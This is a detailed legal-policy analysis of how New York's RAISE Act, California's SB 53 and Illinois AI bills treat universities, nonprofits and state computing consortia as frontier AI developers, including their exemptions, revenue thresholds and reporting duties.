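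The ads were titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth" and warned that the bill would slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in the state. Field's article drew attention mainly because of the Alliance's members. They included companies such as Meta, IBM, Intel and Oracle, but also New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania.

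Field asked these institutions whether they knew they had become part of an ad campaign against an AI safety bill. Only Northeastern responded, and it did not comment before publication. Field also lists ties between some of the universities and AI companies, including Northeastern's agreement with Anthropic to give 50,000 students and staff access to Claude. But these ties are not evidence that the universities opposed the bill, and Field does not report that any university approved the campaign or paid for it. The article shows only that universities belonged to a group that opposed the bill. This is much weaker evidence of academic opposition than the 2024 letters on SB 1047, which professors signed by name.

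The Alliance's ads probably made little difference, since other opponents were larger. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) lists the RAISE Act among the bills on which Alphabet and Meta concentrated their spending, and a political action committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran ads against Bores. Less than three weeks after the Alliance's campaign began, Hochul had reportedly proposed a near-total rewrite (Field, 2025, *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*). More than 150 parents asked her to sign the bill unchanged. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, accused the industry of a "scorched-earth campaign" against basic protections.

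The bill Hochul signed in December was legally still the June text, although Field described it as a rewrite. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the amendments Hochul had agreed with the sponsors were not yet part of the law. The June exemption was therefore enacted law until 2026, when the legislature replaced it with one that is wider but covers fewer institutions.

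### The Alliance's two objections to the exemption

In its campaign page *Don’t let the RAISE Act drive New York’s innovators, researchers, and businesses*, the AI Alliance objected that the exemption did nothing about the safety of models that universities produce. It also warned that companies might stop working with academics in New York, or move their research out of the state, because the exemption did not cover the companies.

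The Alliance was right about the text on the first point. A frontier model is just as dangerous when a university trains it, and an exempt university would not have had to test its model, protect the weights or tell the state if someone stole them. A coalition of trade associations and think tanks had made a similar argument against an earlier version in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The coalition asked why the state should exempt any models if it thought they were inherently dangerous, and concluded that the bill was unnecessary. Its example was Empire AI, which it thought the bill exempted. Neither the March Senate text nor the June text mentions Empire AI, and the consortium is not itself a college, so at most its member universities were exempt for their own research.

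Cameron Miller, a management professor at Syracuse University, also raised the objection about joint research in amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*. He argued that the exemption's "ambiguous language" did not clearly protect partnerships between universities and companies, and cited a project in which Google DeepMind and Yale had found a possible new route to cancer therapies. He also feared that developers would have to wait for government approval before deploying their models, but the bill did not require this.

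The bill would have changed little in most partnerships of this kind. Google would have had the same duties for its frontier models whether or not it worked with Yale, and Yale would not have become a large developer by using a model Google had trained. Moving research to New Jersey would have done little to avoid the bill's requirements, because they covered any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York. In *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*, MultiState predicted that this provision would create a de facto national standard.

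The objection is stronger in two less common situations, where Miller was right that the exemption did not clearly protect joint work. In the first, a company wants to share an unreleased frontier model with chemists at Columbia. Because the chemists would be using the model as a tool, not evaluating it, the company would be deploying it and would need its protocol and safeguards in place first. The company could avoid this by keeping the model in-house or, if the model was not otherwise used in New York, by working with chemists in another state. In the second, a company and a university train a frontier model together. The bill defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the partners might have counted as a single large developer, and it is unclear how an exemption for only one of them would have applied.

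The Alliance overstated its case elsewhere on the page. It wrote that the bill had no exception for research and development, but the bill did not count training, developing or evaluating a model as deploying it. It also wrote that the bill would regulate developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a distilled one. The $5 million figure was the minimum for a distilled model to count as a frontier model. To be covered, a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a nonprofit that spent $6 million on distilling someone else's model, and nothing on other frontier models, would have had no duties.

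The two objections call for opposite changes to the exemption. If university models are dangerous, the legislature should have narrowed it, for example by requiring universities to report the theft of a frontier model's weights. If joint research needs protection, the legislature should have extended it to universities' partners, which would have left more models without safeguards. The Alliance proposed neither change and used both objections as reasons to reject the bill, along with a broader complaint that it regulated models based on what developers spent on them rather than what the models could do. Someone who accepts that complaint can consistently hold both objections, but the remedy would then be a different test for which models to regulate, not a redrafted exemption.

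The Center for AI Safety defended the exemption, writing that the bill's carve-outs focused the legal burden on "the handful of firms capable of creating catastrophic harms". The sponsors likewise emphasized in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that the duties applied to the largest developers. Bores told the IAPP that the bill largely repeated commitments that developers had already made voluntarily. A company that kept those commitments would have had little new to do before sharing a model with a university.

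This is a reasonable answer on joint research, at least for companies that keep their promises. It works less well for models that universities train themselves. If only a handful of companies can train frontier models, the thresholds already exclude universities, so the exemption has no effect. The exemption matters only once a university can train such a model, and by then the supporters' reason for it no longer holds.

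## California's SB 53: no exemption for universities or nonprofits

Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Newsom signed it on September 29. The act has no exemption for universities, nonprofits or research. It also lacks the cost threshold that kept academic labs outside SB 1047, so it would cover a university that trained a frontier model on donated or unusually cheap computing. In practice, research institutions fall outside the law only because they train models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

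SB 53 originally dealt only with CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, and with whistleblowers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's (2025) analysis of a March version. Wiener added the publication duties that summer, after Newsom's expert group had reported. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which collects the official digests of successive versions, shows that the bill at that point placed its duties only on "large developers".

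The last amendments, on September 5, probably extended the bill to some small nonprofits. They created the class of frontier developers, which has no minimum revenue. A nonprofit with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue, which the earlier draft had apparently left out, would now have some duties. The amendments otherwise narrowed the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

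The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists the University of California and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI among the bill's registered supporters. The list gives no reasons, but the bill required much less of developers than SB 1047 had, and it proposed to put CalCompute at UC.

### How a university becomes a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer without mentioning sales, profit or the purpose of the training. If Stanford began a training run planned at 1.1 × 10^26 operations to study how a model's abilities emerge, it would be a frontier developer from the first day. It would presumably remain one, because the act sets no end date for the status.

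The definition also suggests that a lab does not become a frontier developer by training a large open-weight model a little further, because the developer must be someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing. A lab that uses 10^21 operations to fine-tune a model that a company trained with 2 × 10^26 has not used that amount itself. The Assembly committee similarly described a frontier developer as someone with access to enough compute to reach the threshold. A court could still count the company's run against the lab, since the developer definition refers back to the model definition, but that reading fits the words less well.

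### Duties and penalties

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the act dropped SB 1047's pre-training requirements. Once training has begun, a university or nonprofit would have the same duties as any other frontier developer. It would have to report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It would have to provide a basic transparency report when it deploys a model. Its statements about catastrophic risk would have to be honest, though a misleading statement is not a violation if it was reasonable and made in good faith. It would also have to protect whistleblowers and inform safety staff of their right to report serious dangers and violations.

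The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many academic labs have nobody in such a role. A doctoral student on a fellowship who noticed a problem might not be an employee, and the September amendments removed protection for contractors.

Large frontier developers must also have a safety framework and add risk summaries to their transparency reports. The Future of Privacy Forum says all frontier developers must provide these summaries, but the text of SB 53 requires them only from large ones.

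About every three months, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if they never release a model. A university that qualified as a large developer and kept a frontier model on campus for its own scientists would therefore have to send these summaries, but it would not have to publish a transparency report.

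Only large frontier developers face civil penalties under SB 53, according to the full text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or not following its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalties.

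A smaller nonprofit that ignored the same reporting duties would break the law but face no civil penalty under that section. It could still face a lawsuit under the whistleblower rules, which apply to frontier developers of any size. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating and can award the employee legal fees.

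### The revenue test applied to universities

The act does not specify how its $500 million revenue test applies to universities, so the classifications here are interpretations of its text. Like the Illinois act, it counts gross revenue from any source, whether or not the organization makes a profit.

Stanford takes in several billion dollars a year from sources such as tuition, research grants, gifts and its endowment. If it trained a frontier model, it would be a large frontier developer even if it gave the model away and earned nothing from AI. Its hospitals' revenue would also count, because an affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Stanford would exceed $500 million without its hospitals, but a smaller university might exceed that amount only if a hospital's revenue were included.

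The Allen Institute for AI operates on a far smaller scale and would almost certainly be in the class with lighter obligations, assuming the law reaches developers in other states.

| If it trained and released a frontier model | Stanford | Allen Institute for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency report | With risk summaries | Basic |
| Protection of safety staff | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel | Yes |
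| Safety framework | Yes | No |
| Regular summaries of internal-use risk | Yes | No |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

The act does not define "gross revenues". This matters more to nonprofits than to companies because nonprofits get much of their income from donations. If gifts count as revenue, a small institute that received $600 million from a donor in 2027 to train a frontier model would be a large frontier developer throughout 2028 and could return to the class with lighter requirements in 2029. If the donor were a foundation that also controlled the institute, the foundation's revenue would count toward the institute's total every year.

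In its June 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Newsom's expert group had warned against sorting developers by size. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted the warning in a letter reproduced in the Assembly committee's analysis. The group wrote that thresholds based on a developer's properties could miss small companies with powerful models, such as DeepSeek in China. They could also catch large companies in other industries that were "simply exploring the use of AI", because such thresholds may not separate the AI work from the rest of the business. The group was writing about companies, but they may also fail to distinguish a university's one ambitious computer science lab from its medical center.

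SB 53 applies the revenue test only to developers that have already met the compute threshold, so a hospital chain that experiments with small models has no duties, however high its revenue. A small company above 10^26 operations still has the basic duties, although the trade associations' letter wrongly described the bill as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Putting Stanford in the class with heavier duties is also defensible. The Assembly committee explained the two classes as a way to ask more of better-resourced developers, and a university that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford to write a safety framework. But the test measures the university's resources, and the lab that has to do the work may control very little of that money.

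### Public universities

SB 53 does not define "person", unlike SB 1047, New York's 2025 bill and the Illinois act. The University of California therefore cannot claim to be exempt on the ground that the text limits the term to nongovernmental entities.

There are good reasons to think the act covers UC. In legal usage, "person" normally includes corporations, and California's constitution describes the Regents, who run the university, as a corporation. The act uses "natural person" for human beings, which suggests that "person" alone is broader. Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and a model's risks do not depend on whether its developer is public or private.

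UC could argue that it is not a "person" under the act. California courts often presume that general words such as "person" exclude government bodies, at least where including them would interfere with the state's sovereign powers. Requiring UC to publish a web page or report an accident seems unlikely to interfere with those powers, but a lawsuit by the attorney general for penalties might. California's constitution also gives the Regents broad independence in running the university. In addition, the act's findings refer to companies and "industry actors" when discussing whom to regulate, and mention universities only to praise their research. UC is probably a "person", but this is less certain than for Stanford.

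If UC is covered, it easily meets the revenue test. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) puts UC's budget at $61.6 billion in 2025–26, more than 120 times the threshold. The Regents are the legal entity for all ten campuses, so a lab at UC Merced, one of the smallest, would be classified the same way as one at Berkeley.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. This could affect UC, which runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the US Department of Energy, and Stanford, which runs another of the department's laboratories. If such a contract prohibited a university from disclosing an incident, the university would not have to report it to California, but its other duties under SB 53 would remain.

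### Sharing and releasing a model

SB 53's definition of deploying a model excludes only access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. The definition does not depend on price, so a free release counts as deployment. A nonprofit that posts a model's weights for anyone to download is making the model available for copying and modification, so it must publish a transparency report by the time of the release.

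The exception covers much of the cooperation between AI researchers. A university could send its model to another lab to be tested for dangerous abilities, or bring in outside engineers to help finish training it, without either counting as deployment. Research on how the model works internally is less clear. It would probably count as evaluation if the aim were to find out whether the model is safe or reliable, but perhaps not if the researchers only wanted to learn about neural networks in general.

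The exception doesn't cover using the model as a research tool, but this matters only if a third party gets access. If Stanford's chemists used a Stanford model to search for catalysts, the university would not be deploying it, because they belong to the same institution. Stanford would be deploying the model if it gave chemists at Caltech access for the same work. SB 1047 would have required a risk assessment and safeguards in both cases. Students are harder to classify because they belong to the university but are legally separate from it. A university that offered its model to every undergraduate would be wise to publish the report.

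A nonprofit might try to use the exception by releasing weights under a research-only license. This would be hard to defend, because the license would have to limit users to developing or evaluating that model, and research includes many other uses. The exception would also save little work, because open-weight developers usually publish a model card that can double as the transparency report. An institute in the lighter class might need to add only a few lines. A large university would have more work, because its report must describe risk assessments carried out under its framework.

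Developers of open-weight models must also report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models after release, though they cannot monitor what other people do with the copies. The three trade associations asked the legislature to specify that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but it passed the bill without doing so. The burden is limited because the 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, and the act does not require it to look for incidents. But if an institute learned that a modified copy of its model had helped to cause a disaster, it would be safer to report this than to argue that the copy was no longer its model.

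### CalCompute

SB 53 offers researchers computing power, which many of them need more than an exemption. It would come from CalCompute, a planned computing cluster carried over from SB 1047. The Assembly committee explained that academic institutions lack the computing power to match the scale of large developers' research, and so cannot keep pace with the technology they are supposed to study. Wiener's office described the cluster as a way to give startups and researchers the resources "to develop large-scale AI systems".

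The act creates a consortium to design the CalCompute cluster, but does not provide for building it. The consortium has 14 unpaid members and sits within the state's Government Operations Agency. Four members come from UC, other academic institutions and national laboratories, and the rest are technology experts, union representatives and public interest advocates. Their design must include a fully owned and hosted cloud platform, with staff to run it and help people use it. The consortium must try to place CalCompute within UC, which could then accept private donations for it.

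The agency is supposed to give the legislature the consortium's report by January 1, 2027. The report must estimate the cost of building and maintaining the cluster, suggest funding sources, and recommend how to choose the users and projects the cluster will support. The consortium then dissolves, and the legislature would still have to decide whether to build the cluster.

However, the section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. The agency estimated that the consortium's work would cost $2.5 million, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that campaigns for the cluster, wrote that the legislature had not yet appropriated any money. The coalition was still collecting nominations for the consortium, although nobody could appoint its members yet.

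There is little sign that this has changed. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing on May 28, lists five items for the Government Operations Agency, none for CalCompute. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) doesn't list CalCompute either. Neither document covers the whole state budget, so the money could be elsewhere in it. The January deadline has no legal force unless CalCompute is funded.

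inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that California's community college system is asking the state for $21 million to develop a more independent AI network, and that UC is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. The aim is a cheaper alternative to products such as ChatGPT. Even if the colleges spent the full $21 million renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, they could perform only about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of SB 53's threshold.

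CalCompute and an exemption would help universities in different ways, and the committee analyses do not present one as a substitute for the other. An exemption costs the state nothing but does not help a lab that cannot afford a frontier training run. A large enough public cluster would make such runs possible, but universities that used it for them would then fall under SB 53. A professor who trained a frontier model on CalCompute would probably make the university a large frontier developer. New York avoided this result by exempting both its consortium and academic research.

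### Thresholds and possible changes

The expert group did not recommend a single threshold for all purposes. In the passages the Assembly committee quotes, it agreed with earlier researchers that no single metric could suit every kind of AI system and risk. It pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which lets regulators consider measures other than compute, such as a model's abilities or number of users. Above all, it wanted governments to be able to change both the thresholds and the metrics as the technology developed. The group did not propose separate treatment for academic developers in these passages.

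The committee likewise discussed academics as researchers who lack computing power and as people to consult, but did not consider whether they might become frontier developers. It expected that, as training becomes more efficient, developers will need less compute to produce a model capable of catastrophic harm. If the legislature lowered the threshold for that reason, universities could come under the law without training larger models than they do now.

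Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions. Under the final act, the California Department of Technology reviews them every year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. The department's public comment page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies to send their views before June 1, 2026. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. As of August 2026, the state's listing for the recommendations, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filed report.

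The department must aim for a definition of "frontier developer" that covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier", and a university that used 10^26 operations to recreate a model several years old could argue that it is not at the frontier. The definition of "large frontier developer" is supposed to cover well-resourced developers, so the department could recommend using spending on AI instead of total revenue as the measure, which would move some universities into the class with lighter obligations.

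An exemption for academic research would be harder to reconcile with these instructions. The department has to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can look up a university's revenue and roughly estimate its training compute, but they would have much more trouble telling whether a project was really academic.

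## New York's 2026 amendments: a wider exemption for fewer institutions

On March 27, 2026, Governor Hochul signed the amendments that she and the RAISE Act's sponsors had agreed on in December. The amending bill, *A. 9449*, replaces the entire 2025 article with one modeled on California's SB 53. The new article has no cost threshold, so a university that trained a frontier model on cheap computing would now need the exemption. The amendments also rewrote the exemption and extended it to Empire AI, the state's computing consortium.

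The 2025 text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so its exemption may technically have been in force for about a week in March. The amendments then postponed the whole act to January 1, 2027.

### How the wording changed

The exemption used to be part of the definition of "large developer". The New York State Senate now publishes it as a separate section, § 1426 of the General Business Law.

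| | 2025 clause | 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | The university is not a "large developer" | "Nothing in this article shall apply" |
| Institutions | Accredited colleges and universities anywhere | Only those "in New York state" |
| Exempt activity | Academic research | Academic research "regarding artificial intelligence models" |
| Empire AI | Not mentioned | Exempt by name |
| Sale of all rights in a model | The buyer becomes the large developer | No rule |

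The 2025 version of the RAISE Act imposed duties only on large developers, so excluding universities from that class exempted them from every duty. The new article also imposes duties on smaller frontier developers, and under the old clause Columbia would still have had to produce transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports. Section 1426 removes those duties too, along with the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If someone stole the weights of an exempt research model and people died as a result, the RAISE Act would not require the university to tell the state.

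The university could still report an incident voluntarily, because the regulator must set up a reporting channel open to the public as well as to developers. The act protects incident reports from public records requests. But that protection is in the article that does not apply to the university, so it is unclear whether a voluntary report would be confidential.

The new position also settles whether a university could train a model for research, then use it for any purpose and remain exempt. It could not, because section 1426 exempts the university from the article only "to the extent" that it is engaging in research. The duties would apply once it used the model for something else, but not to any research that continued on the same model.

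The words "in New York state" exclude Stanford, MIT and every other university outside the state, all of which could have used the 2025 clause. A summary that describes the exemption as covering "accredited colleges and universities" would therefore be accurate only for the 2025 text. The act does not specify whether a university must have its main campus in the state, so a Boston university with a campus in Manhattan is a borderline case.

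The phrase "regarding artificial intelligence models" may narrow the exemption further. A lab that studies how a frontier model learns is clearly doing research on AI models. A chemistry department that uses the same model to look for catalysts is doing academic research, but arguably not research regarding a model. The principle that added words should have some effect supports this narrow reading, but the result would be odd. A university would come under the act if its botanists used the model to classify plants, but not if its computer scientists tested whether the model helps people design pathogens. Courts often interpret "regarding" broadly, and the legislature may have added the phrase only to match the subject of the article. A university whose botanists use its own frontier model would therefore probably be exempt, though the wording leaves some doubt.

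The 2026 amendments drop the rule on selling a model. Under New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), a company that buys a finished frontier model does not become a frontier developer. Suppose Columbia trains a model for research and sells all its rights in it to a spin-out. The spin-out would have been a large developer under the 2025 text, but it can now sell access to the model with no duties, unless it has also trained a frontier model itself. Columbia would probably have to publish a transparency report at the time of the sale, because handing over the weights is deployment and selling a model is not research. After that, nobody who controls the model would have to report incidents or follow a safety framework. This gap is larger than any in the 2025 clause, and any buyer can use it, not only university spin-outs.

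### What the governor explained

In her December signing memorandum, Hochul objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), which quotes the passage, says the amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, she approved the bill on the condition that the legislature formally pass the agreed amendments.

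This explains the rewrite but not the new exemption, because California has no exemption for New York to copy. Part of the change probably followed from the new structure, since once the law had two classes of developer, the sponsors could no longer put the exemption in the definition of one of them. Naming Empire AI also fits Assemblymember Bores's earlier remark that he saw the bill as aligned with the consortium's work. The location limit is harder to explain. The legislature may have wanted to exempt institutions that the state charters and helps to fund, and had no similar reason to exempt out-of-state universities such as Stanford.

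### Empire AI and the Binghamton center

Hochul launched the Empire AI consortium in April 2024. CNYBJ's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* reported a state investment of $275 million and seven founding members: Cornell, Columbia, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the State University of New York (SUNY), the City University of New York, and the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute in Manhattan. By December 2025 the consortium had ten members, according to HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025).

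Section 1426 exempts two bodies, the consortium and the institute, as defined in section 361 of the Economic Development Law. Public.Law's *N.Y. Economic Development Law Section 361* defines the consortium as the nonprofit corporation created to construct and manage the institute. New York State Senate's *New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024) describes the institute as a state-owned research and computing facility at the University at Buffalo, a SUNY campus.

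Neither body has to be doing research to be exempt. The RAISE Act would not stop Empire AI from training a frontier model, selling access to it and leaving any accident unreported. It is unlikely to do so, because the consortium is a nonprofit and the institute's legal purpose is to promote responsible research and the public-interest uses of AI. But those limits do not require a safety framework or incident reports. From May 2027, a state development corporation must publish a yearly report on the institute, according to Counsel Stack's *Empire AI consortium reports* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate requires that report to assess whether the institute's contractor is complying with its contract and, once the institute is fully operational, to describe noteworthy projects. This information would help the public judge the state's investment but would reveal little about a model's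 safety.

Empire AI's members and users still need the exemption for universities. The Flatiron Institute cannot rely on it because it is not an accredited college. Flatiron could therefore have duties that Cornell does not, even if both trained a model on the same machines for the same kind of study.

New York is also setting up a center to test other developers' models. On November 10, 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, another SUNY campus. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, says the center will bring together more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their home institutions and use Empire AI's computers. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and SUNY initially invested $25 million in research. The interim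 directors come from Cornell Tech and Columbia.

Section 1426 does not mention the center, and "the institute" is defined as the one in Buffalo. The center probably does not need an exemption, because testing a company's model does not make the tester a frontier developer, and a company that gives the center access mainly for evaluation is not deploying the model. If the center's scientists trained a frontier model of their own, whether the work was exempt would depend on who was legally responsible for the training. That would presumably be Columbia for a team at Columbia and SUNY for a team at Binghamton.

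### Five developers under the new law

The following table assumes that each developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The results are interpretations of the text, which no court has yet applied.

| Developer | Result | Words that decide it | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell lab that publishes a model's weights | Probably no duties | "academic research" | Fairly high |
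| The same lab on a company-sponsored project | Depends on the contract | "academic research" | Low |
| MIT, offering a model to New Yorkers | All the duties of a large frontier developer | "in New York state" | High |
| SUNY campus | No duties for research, probably none for other uses | "nongovernmental" in the definition of "person" | High for research, moderate for other uses |
| Independent nonprofit with modest revenue | Basic duties, no civil penalties | "accredited colleges and universities" | High |

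Cornell is exempt when it trains a model in order to study it. Publishing the weights raises the same question as under the 2025 clause, whether a release that lets companies build products on the model still counts as research. The new wording helps Cornell a little, since releasing a model so that others can examine it is close to the core of research "regarding" AI models. If a court decided the release went beyond research, Cornell would have needed a safety framework and a transparency report with risk summaries before posting the weights, because its revenue puts it in the large class.

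The act still does not define academic research. Company funding alone should not disqualify a university project, because companies pay for a good deal of ordinary university science. A court or regulator could borrow a test from federal export rules, which define "fundamental research" as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Under that test, a sponsored project would qualify if the professors run it and may publish freely, but not if the sponsor can keep the results secret.

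Even if the training qualifies, Cornell might lose the exemption when it delivers the model. Giving the sponsor a copy to use in a product is deployment, which is hard to describe as research. Giving it a copy only for evaluation would not be deployment. The exemption never covers the sponsor. A sponsor that only pays for the training has not trained a model, but one that supplies engineers and helps run the training may itself be a frontier developer.

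The location limit excludes MIT from the exemption, and the act still covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York. If MIT developed such a model, it would have to write a framework, register and pay a share of the regulator's costs, even if it offered the model free for academic study. It could avoid these duties by keeping the model out of New York, but that would be difficult if it published the weights.

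MIT might challenge the limit in court. The US Constitution restricts states' power to discriminate against interstate commerce, and in *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997) the Supreme Court applied this rule to nonprofits, striking down a Maine property tax exemption that favored charities serving mainly state residents. New York could reply that exempting its own universities is less risky because it supervises them in other ways. Even if MIT won, a court could remove the exemption for New York universities instead of extending it to everyone, because the amending bill keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part.

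A SUNY campus has two independent defenses for its research. It is an accredited university in the state, and it is probably not a "person" because the new article keeps the "nongovernmental" wording. The second defense would also cover commercial uses.

There are two reasons to doubt that the act excludes state bodies such as SUNY. State law makes SUNY a corporation, and the act's list of persons includes corporations, though its closing words imply that it covers only private ones. Section 1426 also exempts a state-owned institute by name, which would hardly be necessary if the act never reached state bodies, although legislators sometimes add unnecessary exemptions to be safe. SUNY's research grants are also administered by a private nonprofit, the Research Foundation for SUNY. If the foundation were the legal party that carried out the training, it would be a "person" and could not easily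 claim to be an accredited college.

An independent nonprofit institute that did exactly what the Cornell lab did would have the basic duties of any frontier developer, wherever its offices are, as long as its model reaches New York. The amendments removed the act's civil penalties for such an institute if its revenue is no more than $500 million, but it still has to comply.

### Registration and the regulator's costs

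If Columbia trained a model as exempt research and then offered it to a separately incorporated hospital for writing up patients' notes, it would be deploying the model for a practical use. Columbia would lose the exemption for that service and become subject to the rules for large frontier developers. *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) would then prohibit it from acting to "develop, deploy, or operate" the model in the state for that purpose until it had filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. A university that discovered the requirement late would have to suspend the service while it registered.

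Columbia would file a short statement giving its legal and business names, the addresses of its offices in the state and three contacts. The ownership questions apply to companies, and a nonprofit university has no shareholders to list. Columbia would have to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changed materially or it sold the model. The state would add Columbia to a public list of registered developers.

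Failing to file, or to correct false information, can cost $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. The attorney general can separately seek court penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The share of costs is harder to predict. The Department of Financial Services must divide the full cost of administering the act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify how to calculate them. If the cost were $5 million a year and ten developers registered, each would pay $500,000 under an equal split. If the department instead divided the cost by revenue, and Columbia had $6 billion of the developers' combined $1.2 trillion, it would pay 0.5%, or $25,000. A university would therefore have a strong interest in division by revenue. The department has long experience with such charges. According to its testimony to the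 New York State Assembly, it gets all its funding from the organizations it regulates.

Those organizations are mostly banks and insurers, so Columbia would be an unusual addition. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the department has a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, and contrasts New York's choice of agency with California's, the Office of Emergency Services. Most universities would probably worry more about the department's enforcement than about the registration form.

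### Rules and further amendments

Hochul proposed the new regulator in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services. It had no full-time employees until September, when Hochul announced the technology lawyer Marc Gilman as deputy director (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced her own unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

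DIGIT may adopt the rules it needs to implement the act. That power should let it define academic research and settle how the exemption treats sponsored projects and open licenses. A rule could not extend the exemption to MIT or to independent nonprofits, because the statute excludes them. News coverage of the office's first months deals with hiring, registration and incident reports, and mentions no rule or guidance on academic research. A university unsure whether a project is exempt could publish a basic transparency report as a precaution with little extra work, but preparing a full safety framework would take much more.

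From January 2028, DIGIT must also report every year on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the act. Universities do not have to report incidents in exempt research, so the office may have no evidence on whether the exemption is safe.

The legislature may change the law before then. At the end of October 2026, Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), it would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and would let DIGIT limit the computing power used for training. It would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. This spending test is meant to cover well-funded companies that have little revenue because they have no products yet. It would also suit universities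 better than the current test of total revenue. Hochul has promised her own proposals to expand the state's AI safety laws, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

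## Illinois's SB 315 and bills in other states

When Illinois legislators wrote SB 315, they left out an academic exemption that an earlier Illinois bill had taken from New York. Representative Daniel Didech filed the earlier bill, HB 4705, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, in January 2026. Its definition of "frontier developer" excludes "accredited colleges and universities", but only "to the extent that the colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". New York's 2025 bill has almost the same clause, word for word. HB 4705 also copied New York's rule that anyone who buys all the rights in a model takes over as its developer. SB 315 has neither provision, although Didech was its House sponsor by late May, as The X Radio's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (2026) reports.

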